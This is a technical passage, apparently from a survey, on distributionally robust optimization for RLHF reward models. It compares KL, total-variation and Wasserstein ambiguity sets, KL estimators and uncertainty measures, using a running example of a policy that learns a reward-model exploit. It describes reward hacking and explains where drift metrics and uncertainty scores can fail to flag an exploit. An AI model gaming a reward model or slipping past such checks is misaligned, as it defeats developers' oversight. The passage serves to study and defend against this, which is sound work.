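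But the two divergences that allow popping, reversed KL and total variation, don't limit where the mass goes. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) observe in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that under reversed KL, the amount of mass that can move depends only on the radius and not on how extreme the destination is. The same is true of total variation. If −5 is the lowest true reward any answer can have, a total variation set of radius 0.1 around the reference policy has a worst case of about −0.50, because the adversary replaces a tenth of the answers, starting with the good ones, with the worst possible answer. Any other policy would lose a tenth of its answers in the same way, whether or not it had learned the exploit, so this loss gives training no reason to avoid the exploit.

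Such a set makes sense when the contamination is arbitrary. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, suggest total variation sets for samples containing outliers, with the radius set to the fraction of outliers. But Kuhn and colleagues report that the literature on total variation mostly uses a restricted set, which requires Q to stay within the centre's support. Reweighting recorded comparisons, as Mandal and colleagues do, imposes that condition automatically.

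### The policy and the sample as centres

Whether an exploit lies outside the support depends on which distribution the developers put at the centre of the set. A language model gives every output some probability, because its last step, the softmax, exponentiates a score for each token, and exponentials are never zero. KL and chi-squared sets centred on the full reference policy therefore exclude no outputs. If the reference policy gives the exploit a probability of 1 in 10,000, a policy that always produces the exploit has a KL divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from the reference policy, and a KL set with at least that radius includes it.

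Algorithms that learn from human comparisons can't use this centre directly, because the comparisons cover only a sample. In the example, the 2,000 labelled answers miss the exploit with probability 0.82. The sample then gives the exploit zero probability, and so does every distribution in the KL or chi-squared set around it, whatever the radius. The set therefore excludes the reference policy, which gives the exploit a probability of 0.0001. The next table compares the two centres, again with an adversary that knows the true reward. It assumes that the sample missed the exploit and otherwise matches the reference policy's proportions.

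| KL radius (nats) | Lowest average true reward, around the full policy | Lowest average true reward, around the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.72 | 0 |
| 4.77 | −2.93 | 0 |
| 9.21 | −5 | 0 |

When the set is centered on the sample, the worst the adversary can do is make every answer ordinary, which takes a divergence of only 0.105 nats. The worst-case value stays at zero for any larger radius, and a developer could mistake this for a sign that the policy is safe.

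With real answers the gap is wider, because answers longer than a few words almost never repeat and the sample covers a tiny share of the policy's possible outputs. More generally, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) show in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that an f-divergence ball around a sample can contain a continuous true distribution only if it contains every distribution.

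The size of the shift is also limited, because reweighting n equally weighted points can produce a KL divergence of at most log n. The adversary reaches this limit by putting all the weight on one point. The limit is 7.6 nats for 2,000 points and 2.8 nats for a batch of 16 comparisons. The policy trained at β = 1 moved 4.77 nats, so an algorithm that reweights within batches of 16 can't represent its shift, whatever radius the developers choose.

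DRO researchers answer part of this objection well by pointing out that the set doesn't have to contain the true distribution. Liu and colleagues describe work that treats the robust value as the sample average plus a margin proportional to the loss's standard deviation. As long as the class of loss functions is not too complex, the margin corrects for lucky draws even though no distribution in the set equals the true one. The chi-squared result above is the clearest example. This defence works for the distribution that produced the sample, which for a reward model is the reference policy's, but it gives no guarantee for the policy that exists after training.

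Centring the set on the full policy solves the support problem, but the adversary still has no recorded loss to weight for an answer that nobody has judged. Putting more weight on some comparisons also changes the scores of unseen answers, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all its inputs, but the data don't determine whether the exploit's score will rise or fall. The developers would need about 30,000 labelled answers to this single prompt to have a 95% chance of including the exploit at least once.

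### When reweighting labelled examples changes little

Even for shifts within the support, weighting examples individually may achieve less than the worst-case objective suggests. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved three results about f-divergence sets and classifiers.

The simplest case is the error rate, where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The adversary can then only shift weight from correct examples to mistaken ones, and at a given radius the amount it can shift depends only on the error rate. At a KL radius of 0.5, a classifier with a 10% error rate has a worst-case error of just under 50%, and one with a 20% error rate has a worst-case error of 66%. Until the worst-case error reaches 100%, classifiers rank in the same order by worst-case error as by ordinary error.

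The other two results cover the smooth losses that training uses instead of the error rate. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, robust training has a solution that makes the same decisions as the best classifier for that distribution. For limited models that output a single number and are trained on finite data, any point where robust training settles is also a point where ordinary training could settle under a steeper loss, one that penalizes badly wrong examples more sharply. A steeper loss also makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

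Hu and colleagues attributed the problem to the mismatch between the training loss and the error rate, and to the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. They proposed grouping examples, for instance by category or by time and place of collection, and letting the adversary change only how common each group is. In the KL version, a group's weight is proportional to exp(L/γ), where L is the group's average loss and γ is a constant chosen by binary search to match the radius.

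They compared ordinary, per-example robust and group-robust training with linear classifiers on eight datasets, using 50 random splits of each. They measured the error rate after the worst reweighting of categories within a KL radius of 0.5. On a letter-recognition dataset, this worst-case error was 36.6% for ordinary training, 34.7% for per-example training and 22.5% for group training, but group training raised the error rate without reweighting from 14.3% to 19.3%. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the three worst-case errors were 14.4%, 15.9% and 13.8%. Group training did not help on a satellite-image dataset, where its worst-case error was 39.6%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training and 47.9% for per-example training.

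The steeper-loss result applies to reward models because the comparison loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Reweighting individual comparisons within an f-divergence set therefore amounts to training on the same comparisons with a steeper loss. Labellers disagree and make mistakes, and a steeper loss gives their mistakes more influence. This is consistent with the small gains that Mandal and colleagues found from robust reward models on RewardBench, though it doesn't prove that this is the cause. The error-rate result also applies to benchmarks like RewardBench, since accuracy on pairs is one minus the error rate.

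Robust training can still have an effect. When a model can't fit every example, a steeper loss usually produces a different model, which may do better on a minority of examples. Unlike a classifier, a policy trained from comparisons generates text for users, so changes in its probabilities matter even when it still ranks every recorded pair the same way.

The variance results address a different problem from Hu and colleagues' and so don't rebut them. In the variance results, the radius shrinks as data accumulate, because it allows for sampling error. Hu and colleagues hold it fixed to guard against a real change between training and use. Later work has built on the idea of giving the adversary structure. Şen and colleagues describe methods that optimize for the worst mixture of data sources or the worst subpopulation. Developers could use this approach against known exploits by collecting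 labelled examples of them in a separate group and letting the adversary make that group more common. The reward model would then have to score those answers correctly. This wouldn't cover exploits that nobody has found, because they would have no group.

### Smoothing the divergence

An f-divergence also ignores how similar two outputs are. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with a photograph that lost contrast in a poor camera. They count how many pixels have each of 256 grey levels, then compare the recorded image with the true image and with a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence from the recorded counts is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL set large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. KL divergence compares the counts at each grey level separately, ignoring that level 100 is almost the same shade as level 101. Wasserstein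 distance accounts for this and is smaller for the true image, at 30.7 against 84.0. For language models, an f-divergence places a harmless paraphrase of a labelled answer and a new exploit equally far from the sample if neither appears in it.

Liu and colleagues repair the support problem by letting the sample's points move slightly before they measure the divergence. With P̂ as the sample, their smoothed KL divergence is

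D_ε(P̂, Q) = min over M with d(M, P̂) ≤ ε, of KL(M ‖ Q)

Here M is a slightly blurred version of the sample, with each point spread over its neighbourhood. M can therefore overlap a continuous distribution, and the divergence between them can be finite. The distance d is either Wasserstein or Lévy-Prokhorov. The Lévy-Prokhorov distance allows nearly all of the probability to move a short way and a small remainder to move anywhere.

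These sets are meant to correct the optimizer's curse. For a set of radius r and N observations, the probability that the robust estimate understates the true cost of any available decision falls roughly as e^(−rN). With r = 0.01 and 1,000 observations, that is about 1 in 22,000. When the uncertain quantity can take only finitely many values, the unsmoothed KL set achieves this guarantee, and it is the smallest closed convex set that does. For continuous quantities, Liu and colleagues gave an example with a continuous loss where the unsmoothed set fails. The smoothed sets keep the guarantee for any amount of smoothing, come close to the best possible rate, and are no harder to compute than ordinary KL or Wasserstein sets.

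The guarantee assumes independent observations from a distribution that stays fixed when the decision-maker acts. For a reward model, a smoothed set can therefore cover the reference policy, including the rare answers that its sample missed, but the radius that does this is far too small to cover the trained policy. At r = 0.01, the KL part of the set limits Q to at most about 1% probability on outputs that the blurred sample doesn't reach, while training at β = 1 raises the exploit's probability to 57%. Allowing 57% would require a radius of 0.85, which would also let the adversary put 57% on any other output.

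Şen and colleagues review related combinations designed for corrupted data. One links a Lévy-Prokhorov ball to a KL ball through an intermediate distribution, and another lets the centre of a Wasserstein ball vary within a total variation neighbourhood of the data. These sets can include outputs missing from the sample, but they can't provide labels for them.

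## Sets built on Wasserstein distance

An f-divergence compares two distributions one output at a time and ignores how alike the outputs are. Wasserstein distance starts from a choice about likeness. Developers pick a cost d(y, y′) for moving one unit of probability from output y to output y′, and the distance between distributions P and Q is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other:

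W(P, Q) = min over plans M, of E_M[d(y, y′)]

A plan M is a joint distribution with marginals P over y and Q over y′. It specifies how much probability moves from each y to each y′.

The Wasserstein distance can be worked out by hand when there are only two kinds of answer. Suppose the labelled sample in the running example has 1,800 ordinary answers and 200 good ones, with no exploit, and an ordinary answer lies at distance 1 from a good one. To reach a distribution with 70% ordinary and 30% good answers, a transport plan moves a share t of all answers from ordinary to good and may move a share s back, with t − s = 0.2. The average distance moved is t + s = 0.2 + 2s, which is smallest when s = 0, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2. If the two kinds of answer were near-copies at distance 0.1, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.02. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats in both cases.

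If the exploit is at distance 2 from both kinds, replacing 1% of the ordinary answers with it gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance 0.02 from the sample, whereas the KL divergence is infinite. A Wasserstein set around the sample therefore contains distributions that include answers missing from it.

### The worst case and its dual

The adversary in a Wasserstein set can send each data point anywhere, as long as the average distance stays within the radius ρ. Putting a price λ on distance turns this into a separate search for each data point:

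max over Q with W(Q, P) ≤ ρ, of E_Q[ℓ(y)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_{y∼P}[ max over y′ of ( ℓ(y′) − λ·d(y, y′) ) ] }

One half of this result, that the right-hand side is an upper bound for every λ ≥ 0, has a short proof. For any Q in the set, take the transport plan with the smallest average distance. That average is at most ρ, so adding λ(ρ − average distance) to the expected loss can't lower it. The sum equals λρ plus the average of ℓ(y′) − λ·d(y, y′) over the plan. Replacing each y′ with the point that maximizes this difference can't lower the average, and it gives the right-hand side.

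It is harder to prove that the best λ makes the bound exact. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) proved this in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* for balls centred on a sample and losses that are the maximum of several concave functions. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) proved it for almost any cost function and any centre in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, and Gao and Kleywegt independently published a very similar theorem a few days later. When there are finitely many outputs, as in the running example, the result is ordinary linear-programming duality, as Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) show in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*.

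Take the negative of the true reward as the loss, so that ordinary answers have loss 0, good ones −2 and the exploit 5. At radius 0.1, the right-hand side is

0.1λ + 0.9 · max(0, 5 − 2λ) + 0.1 · max(−2, 5 − 2λ)

which equals 0.20 at λ = 3, 0.15 at λ = 3.5 and 0.20 again at λ = 4. The minimum is 0.15, so the lowest average true reward in the set is −0.15. The adversary reaches it by turning 100 of the 200 good answers into exploits. Gao and Kleywegt show that worst cases around a sample generally look like this: every data point moves to a single destination or stays put, except that one point may split between two.

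### Steepness and the safety margin

A loss is Lipschitz with constant L if moving from one output to another changes it by at most L times the distance between them. Setting λ = L in the dual means that no move is worth its price, so every data point stays where it is and

worst case ≤ E_P[ℓ] + ρ · L

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe the constant L as the maximum steepness of the loss. They show that the bound is exact for a convex loss when the uncertain quantity can take any value in the space. In the running example, the loss rises most steeply from a good answer to the exploit, by 7 over a distance of 2, so L = 3.5.

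| Wasserstein radius | Lowest average true reward | Limit from the Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −2.50 | −3.30 |
| 1.24 | −3.10 | −4.14 |
| 2 | −5 | −6.80 |

The bound is exact until the adversary has no good answers left to convert. After that it is too pessimistic, and at radius 2 it is below the lowest reward of any answer. A radius of 1.24 is just large enough to include the policy trained at β = 1. A KL set around the same sample has a worst case of 0 at every radius above 0.105 nats.

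The bound also applies to reward models. If the distance between two comparisons is the sum of the distances between their answers, the Lipschitz constant of the comparison loss is at most that of the reward model, because the loss changes by no more than the scores do. The worst-case loss is then at most the ordinary loss plus ρ times the reward model's Lipschitz constant. Minimising this bound favours reward models whose scores change gradually. The sharpness penalty that Xu and colleagues use in WDPO is based on a similar principle.

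Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that when the loss is equally steep for every decision, as in the newsvendor problem, the penalty is also equal, so the robust and ordinary problems have the same solutions at any radius.

### New answers with copied labels

When the adversary moves a data point to an answer that nobody has judged, training the reward model on that answer requires a label. The usual choice is to keep the data point's original label. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) does this by making the transport cost of changing a label infinite. Keeping the label assumes that answers close to each other deserve similar judgements.

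When the assumption holds, the method can find and correct an exploit. Suppose a good answer with score 2 beat an ordinary one with score 0, which gives a loss of 0.13. If the adversary replaces the losing answer with the exploit, which scores 10, the loss rises to 8.0. Training on this altered comparison lowers the exploit's score relative to the winner's. The exploit's score only has to fall to that of a good answer, not to its true value of −5, because training the policy then multiplies the exploit's probability by no more than it multiplies the good answer's, and the exploit stays rare.

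The same mechanism does harm when a small change makes an answer bad. Suppose the winning answer gives the correct dose of a medicine, and a nearby answer gives ten times that dose. The reward model correctly scores the overdose at −5. The adversary replaces the winner with the overdose and keeps the label "preferred", which raises the loss from 0.13 to 5.0. Training then raises the overdose's score. The closer the two answers are under the chosen metric, the more easily this replacement fits within the Wasserstein radius, so robust training makes the reward model worse at distinguishing similar answers where the distinction matters most.

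Blanchet and colleagues treat the cost function as a modelling choice and give an example with a finite penalty for changing the label. For a comparison between two answers, flipping the label raises the loss by exactly the difference between their scores, so the adversary flips it when that difference exceeds the penalty. This allows for labelling mistakes, but a single penalty doesn't distinguish which nearby answers should have a different label.

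### Small edits and distant answers

Distance can also measure how much harm a trained policy might do. Let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the amount by which the proxy overrates an answer. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, which here gives

E_π[e] ≤ E_π₀[e] + L_e · W(π, π₀)

where L_e is the steepness of the error. This inequality holds however the policy came to move, so unlike a guarantee for independent samples it also covers an induced shift. In the example, the error rises from 0 to 15 over a distance of 2, so L_e = 7.5. The policy trained at β = 1 is at distance 1.24 from the reference, and the inequality limits its average overrating to 9.3. The actual figure is 8.6.

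However, L_e is unknown and, for text, may be very large. For example, the exploit might be a good answer with one added sentence, which falsely claims that a specialist has approved the advice. That sentence might barely change the answer's embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning. If the exploit is at distance 0.05 from good answers and 1 from ordinary ones, L_e is at least 300. A policy that adds the sentence to every good answer moves by only 0.005, while its average proxy reward rises from 0.2 to 1.0 and its true reward falls from 0.2 to −0.5. Under the same metric, the harmless policy trained at β = 2 moves by 0.14, 28 times as far.

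KL divergence ranks these two policies in the opposite order. Adding the sentence everywhere moves the policy by 0.69 nats, because the reference policy almost never writes that sentence, while training at β = 2 moves it by 0.12 nats. KL is a better warning here because it ignores meaning.

Good answers can also lie far from the data. A correct proof by an unfamiliar method may share little wording or structure with any labelled proof. If the proof lies at distance 5, moving a tenth of the policy's probability to it shifts the policy by a Wasserstein distance of 0.5, more than three times the distance covered at β = 2. Any radius large enough to allow this shift also lets the adversary put the same probability on a worthless answer at the same distance.

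### Choosing a metric for text

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens needed to turn one text into another. It is easy to compute and needs no trained model. But changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" takes about one edit, while a faithful paraphrase may take dozens. Edit distance would at least count the false claim of approval as an addition of ten or fifteen tokens.

A Wasserstein distance based on token embeddings handles paraphrases better than f-divergences do. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must name the animal in a picture of a small cat. The reference policy favours "cat", one trained policy favours "kitten" and another favours "table". KL is infinite for both trained policies, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same for both. The Wasserstein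 distance is smaller for the policy that favours "kitten", because it takes the meanings of tokens into account.

Na and colleagues replaced the KL penalty in RLHF with a Wasserstein distance between the two policies' next-token probabilities. Calculating it exactly requires solving a linear program at every position in the text, which is too slow with a full vocabulary, so they added an entropy term. This gives a smoother distance that can be computed by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. On a dialogue task with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, their method had a higher win rate than KL and the other f-divergences they tried. This suggests that a metric based on meaning can make a useful penalty, but the win rate doesn't measure how well the distance predicts the reward model's errors. It may predict them poorly, because words with opposite meanings, such as "safe"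 and "unsafe", occur in similar contexts and so often have similar embeddings.

The reward model's own hidden states, the numbers inside the network from which it computes a score, have an advantage over both because the distance between two hidden states usually limits the difference between their scores. The last step is usually linear, r̂(y) = w · h(y) + b, where h(y) is the final hidden state, so two scores differ by at most the length of w times the distance between the hidden states. A sentence that raises the score by 8 must therefore change the hidden state noticeably unless w is very long.

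However, if the network assigns an honest answer and a fabricated one the same hidden state, the distance between them is zero under this metric, even though their true rewards may differ by 7. This error is less dangerous under optimization than an inflated score, because the two answers have equal scores and training doesn't favour the fabrication. Training the reward model also changes its hidden states, so the network could reduce distances without correcting any scores. Developers could avoid this by measuring distance with a frozen copy of the model, although the guarantee about score differences would then apply only to that copy's scores.

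To show that a metric tracks reward error, developers would need to test it directly. They could save policies at several stages of training against the reward model, sample their answers, and have people or a gold reward model score them. For each answer they would compute the proxy's error and the distance to the nearest labelled answer. With a useful metric, errors would grow with distance, and almost no large errors would occur close to the data. The average trend isn't enough, because even if only a few answers combine a small distance with a large error, the policy will learn to produce them. In the example with the added sentence, one pair at distance 0.05 with an error of 15 would be enough to reject the embedding.

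The answers must come from policies trained against the reward model, because answers sampled from the reference policy would rarely include an exploit. Developers should also compare each metric with simpler predictors of error, such as answer length or the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. If the log ratio predicts errors just as well, the metric adds nothing beyond KL.

### From adversarial images to language models

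Much of the machinery for Wasserstein sets reached deep learning through adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The early defence was a heuristic: alter each training image in the direction that most increases the loss, then train on the altered image. Sinha and colleagues connected this to DRO. They fixed the price of distance, which they called γ, instead of the radius. Their algorithm draws a training example z₀, uses gradient steps to look for the z that maximizes

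ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀)

and updates the network on that z. This expression is the inner maximum of the dual, with a squared distance as the cost c.

Fixing the penalty γ makes the search manageable. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the squared-distance penalty outweighs any curvature in the loss, and the penalized loss has a single peak that gradient steps can find. Sinha and colleagues' training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The method also gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss at any radius. However, a large γ corresponds to a small radius, so the theory covers only small to moderate changes. For networks with ReLU units, a common component with a kink at zero, they proved that finding the worst change is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

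DRO-REBEL, the algorithm by Sahu and Wells, applies the same dual to language models. In its Wasserstein version, each sampled data point contributes the highest value, over all possible points, of the loss minus a multiplier times a power of the distance from the sampled point. Text is harder to handle than images because it is discrete. A small change to pixel values always produces another image, but a small change to a sentence's embedding may not correspond to any sentence. An adversary restricted to real sentences has to search a huge number of possible edits, and failing to find an exploit doesn't show that none is nearby.

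### Comparing the two families

In operations research, Wasserstein sets can be nearly as convenient to compute with as KL sets. For losses made of finitely many linear pieces, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduce the problem to a linear program whose difficulty doesn't depend on the radius. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) restates the formulas for any discrete centre, which could be a batch of the current policy's outputs. These results don't cover neural networks. *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the exact worst case is generically hard to compute when the loss is not convex.

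How cautious a Wasserstein set is depends on the shape of the loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which all the data sit at one point with loss 0 and every other point has loss 1. In that example, the worst-case expected loss is 1 for any positive radius. Text is close to this case when a single edit can ruin an answer.

Unlike KL sets, Wasserstein sets around a sample can contain a continuous true distribution, but the radius needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues apply Wasserstein distance to reward functions, which avoids measuring distance between texts.

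| | f-divergence sets | Wasserstein sets |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | KL and chi-squared: only outputs the centre can produce. Total variation and reversed KL: other outputs too, however extreme | Any output, at a cost that grows with its distance from the data |
| Labels | The recorded labels, with new weights | Labels copied from nearby outputs, which may deserve different ones |
| Computation | An average and a search over one or two numbers | A search for the worst destination of each data point, easy for some simple losses and NP-hard for ReLU networks |
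| Conservatism | Around a sample, understates the danger of unseen outputs | Depends on the metric: extreme where a small edit ruins an answer, lax where an exploit lies beyond the radius |

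## Measuring how far a policy has moved

A radius helps developers only if they can tell how far their policy has moved. In the running example, they can calculate this distance from three probabilities with a short sum. A real language model has too many possible answers to sum over, so developers estimate the distance from samples. Several of the usual estimates can be small even when the reward model is already failing.

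### Estimating KL from sampled answers

KL(π ‖ π₀) is an average over the trained policy's own answers. To estimate it, developers sample an answer y from that policy and add up the log-probabilities that the policy gave to its tokens. They do the same with the reference policy's log-probabilities for the same tokens and subtract:

k1(y) = log π(y) − log π₀(y)

The average of k1 over many answers is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. Single values vary widely, and they are negative whenever the trained policy is less likely than the reference policy to give the answer. The average over a small sample can therefore be negative, even though the KL divergence never is.

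Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described two alternatives. With u = π₀(y)/π(y), they are

k2(y) = ½ (log u)²

k3(y) = (u − 1) − log u

The estimator k2 relies on all smooth f-divergences reducing to the same quadratic distance, up to a constant, when two distributions are close. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. Under the trained policy, the mean of u is Σ π(y) · π₀(y)/π(y) = 1, so the added term has mean zero and k3 stays unbiased. k3 is never negative because log u never exceeds u − 1.

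Schulman compared the three on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single k1 value was 20 times the KL, against 1.4 times for k2 and k3. At a KL of 0.5, k1 was nearly as precise as k3, and k2 was 25% too high. In the running example, the three estimators have these averages, with the standard deviation of a single answer after the ± sign:

| Estimator | β = 2, true KL 0.12 | β = 1, true KL 4.77 |
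|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.12 ± 0.68 | 4.77 ± 4.55 |
| k2 | 0.24 ± 1.29 | 21.7 ± 18.2 |
| k3 | 0.12 ± 0.43 | 4.77 ± 3.37 |

The advantage of k3 can disappear on real text. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, which moved it 6.76 nats from the reference policy. They drew 4,000 answers to each of 512 prompts. With one answer per prompt, k1 had a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 did worse because the trained policy occasionally wrote a negative review, which it almost never does but the reference policy does often. For such a review u is enormous, which makes the calculation numerically unstable.

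At each position in a sampled answer, both models already compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues' own estimator uses these probabilities to calculate the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, then adds the results over all positions. This estimate is unbiased and never negative, and it lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

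The log ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so developers can report KL per answer or per token. An average of 0.05 nats per token is 1.2 nats for a 24-token answer and 30 nats for a 600-token answer. If the policy learns to write longer answers, the per-token KL can fall while the total rises. The total is the relevant figure here because the reward model scores whole answers.

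Developers also need to know which policy generated the answers, because training often reuses answers from a slightly older version of the policy for speed. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy being measured. On other tokens the function still returns a plausible non-negative number, but that number estimates neither KL(π ‖ π₀) nor the reverse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

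A correct estimate of KL doesn't guarantee a working KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient that each estimator produces when added to the reward or to the training loss. Adding k1 to the loss produces a gradient that averages zero, so it doesn't penalize movement. Only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient. In runs on mathematics problems with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, training was unstable with k1 in the loss and collapsed with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k3 in the loss, the method GRPO uses, even though that gradient is biased. Developers therefore have reason to log the KL separately, even when the objective already penalizes it.

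Even an exact KL is an average, so a rare exploit may contribute little to it. At β = 2 the exploit makes up 1.25% of answers and accounts for half of the 0.12 nats. A sample of 100 answers has a 28% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the k1 estimate is about 0.06 nats on average. Sorting the answers by log ratio is more informative. Among 1,000 answers from this policy, about 12 would be exploits with a log ratio of 4.8, and no other answer would exceed 0.83, so reading the top 1% would reveal the exploit. In long real answers, log ratios vary for many harmless reasons, so an exploit may not stand out as clearly.

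### Importance weights and effective sample size

Another approach starts from the answers that developers already have. The importance weight of a reference answer is w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), and weighting each answer by w turns an average over the reference policy into an estimate of the average over the trained one. If a few answers carry most of the weight, the estimate depends on those few. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted answers:

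n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is 100 when 100 answers have equal weights, and 1 when one answer has all the weight. For a labelled comparison, Ackermann and colleagues multiply the weights of the two answers, because the labeller's choice probability is the same under both policies and cancels. The log weights add, so a policy that has moved K nats on single answers has moved 2K nats on comparisons.

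In the running example at β = 1, an ordinary answer has weight 0.26, a good one 1.9 and the exploit 5,735. On average, the developers would need about 3,300 reference answers to get as much information as one answer from the trained policy would give. But the effective sample size calculated from the 2,000 labelled answers is 845, which is this high only because none of them is an exploit.

The average weight is a check on this. Its expected value under the reference policy is 1, because Σ π₀(y) · π(y)/π₀(y) = 1. In the sample it is 0.43, so the labelled answers represent only 43% of what the trained policy now produces. At β = 2 the check is too weak, because the average weight is 0.988 and its sampling error is about 0.01.

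Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling in a fairly general setting. That is 22,000 answers at 10 nats and about 10¹³ at 30 nats. The exponent doubles for comparisons, so a dataset of 64,000 comparisons, the size that Stiennon and colleagues released, is enough for a policy that has moved roughly 5.5 nats. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived lower limits on the sample size from several divergences and found that KL and chi-squared give sharper limits than total variation.

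The rule hides a condition, which the exact bounds quoted in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) make visible. Applied to the average weight, whose true value is 1, the bound for a sample of n = exp(KL + t) answers is

average error ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 · √( probability that log w exceeds KL + t/2 )

where the probability is over answers from the trained policy. The second term is small only if the log weights cluster around their average, which is the KL. In the example they don't. At β = 1 the rule suggests exp(4.77) = 118 answers, but the exploit's log weight is 8.65 and 57% of the trained policy's answers are exploits. A sample of 118 reference answers contains no exploit 99% of the time. The second term vanishes only at about 280,000 answers, where the bound limits the error to 14%.

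Chi-squared is more sensitive than KL to rare outputs. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that chi-squared depends on squared weights, so a few very large ones dominate it, whereas KL averages their logarithms, which dampens them. Therefore exp(KL) is at most chi-squared plus 1, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. In the example, the two numbers are 118 and 3,289. A large gap is a sign that a few answers have become much more common.

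Practitioners reduce the variance by accepting some bias. Ackermann and colleagues use the weights to retrain the reward model, and they raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1 to make the weights more equal. Shah and colleagues note that the whole-sequence ratio varies so much for long answers that training code often uses per-token ratios instead. Both changes introduce bias because they estimate something other than the average under the current policy.

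### Distance from the reward model's own data

KL from the reference policy is a proxy for the policy's distance from the answers that people labelled, which is the distance that matters. The two agree only if the reference policy generated those answers. Many developers use a public reward model or a public set of comparisons whose answers came from other language models. Their policy then starts training with a KL of zero, no matter how much its answers differ from those the reward model was trained on.

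Suppose the labelled answers in the running example came from another model, which behaves like the reference policy except that it gives the exploit once in 10 million answers instead of once in 10,000. The policy trained at β = 1 is 4.8 nats from the reference policy but 8.7 nats from this other model. Developers could estimate the second figure with the same sampling procedure if they had the other model's probabilities, but they usually don't have them when the answers come from many models, some of them commercial.

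Distances in the reward model's hidden space require only the texts. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, average the reward model's hidden states over an answer's tokens to get a vector h. They average the vectors of a sample of training answers to get a centre m, and compute

distance = 1 − (h · m) / (‖h‖ ‖m‖)

This distance is 0 when h and m point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. It takes little compute, but a single centre describes the data crudely. If the training answers form two separate clusters, the centre lies between them, and an answer that resembles neither cluster can have a distance near zero.

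A finer measure accounts for where the comparisons provide evidence. If d is the difference between the hidden states of the two answers in a comparison, developers can add up the matrices d dᵀ over all comparisons, add a small multiple of the identity, and call the result M. Then √(hᵀ M⁻¹ h) is large when h points in a direction along which the labelled answers hardly differed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvPO, a training method that estimates uncertainty with a matrix built from the reward model's training data. That data is often unavailable to developers who use someone else's reward model.

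Ono and colleagues avoid the need for it by measuring something else. They sample a group of answers to one prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score, which gives the answer's advantage. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For each answer they compute the smallest change to the weights of the reward model's last layer that would flip this sign:

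Δ = |advantage| / ‖h − average h of the group‖

If two answers both score 1 above average, and their hidden states lie 2 and 10 from the group's average, their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1, so the second score counts as less reliable. But the advantage is the dot product of the last layer's weight vector w and the difference between h and the group average. Δ therefore equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and that difference. It is largest for an answer whose hidden state differs from the average only in the direction that the reward model rewards. A successful exploit may be such an answer, and its score would then count as highly reliable.

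### Disagreement among reward models

Developers can also train several reward models, with different random samples of the comparisons or different starting weights, and compare their scores. The usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation across the models. If three models score an unusual proof −1, 2 and 5, the standard deviation is 3, and the average of 2 is not very reliable.

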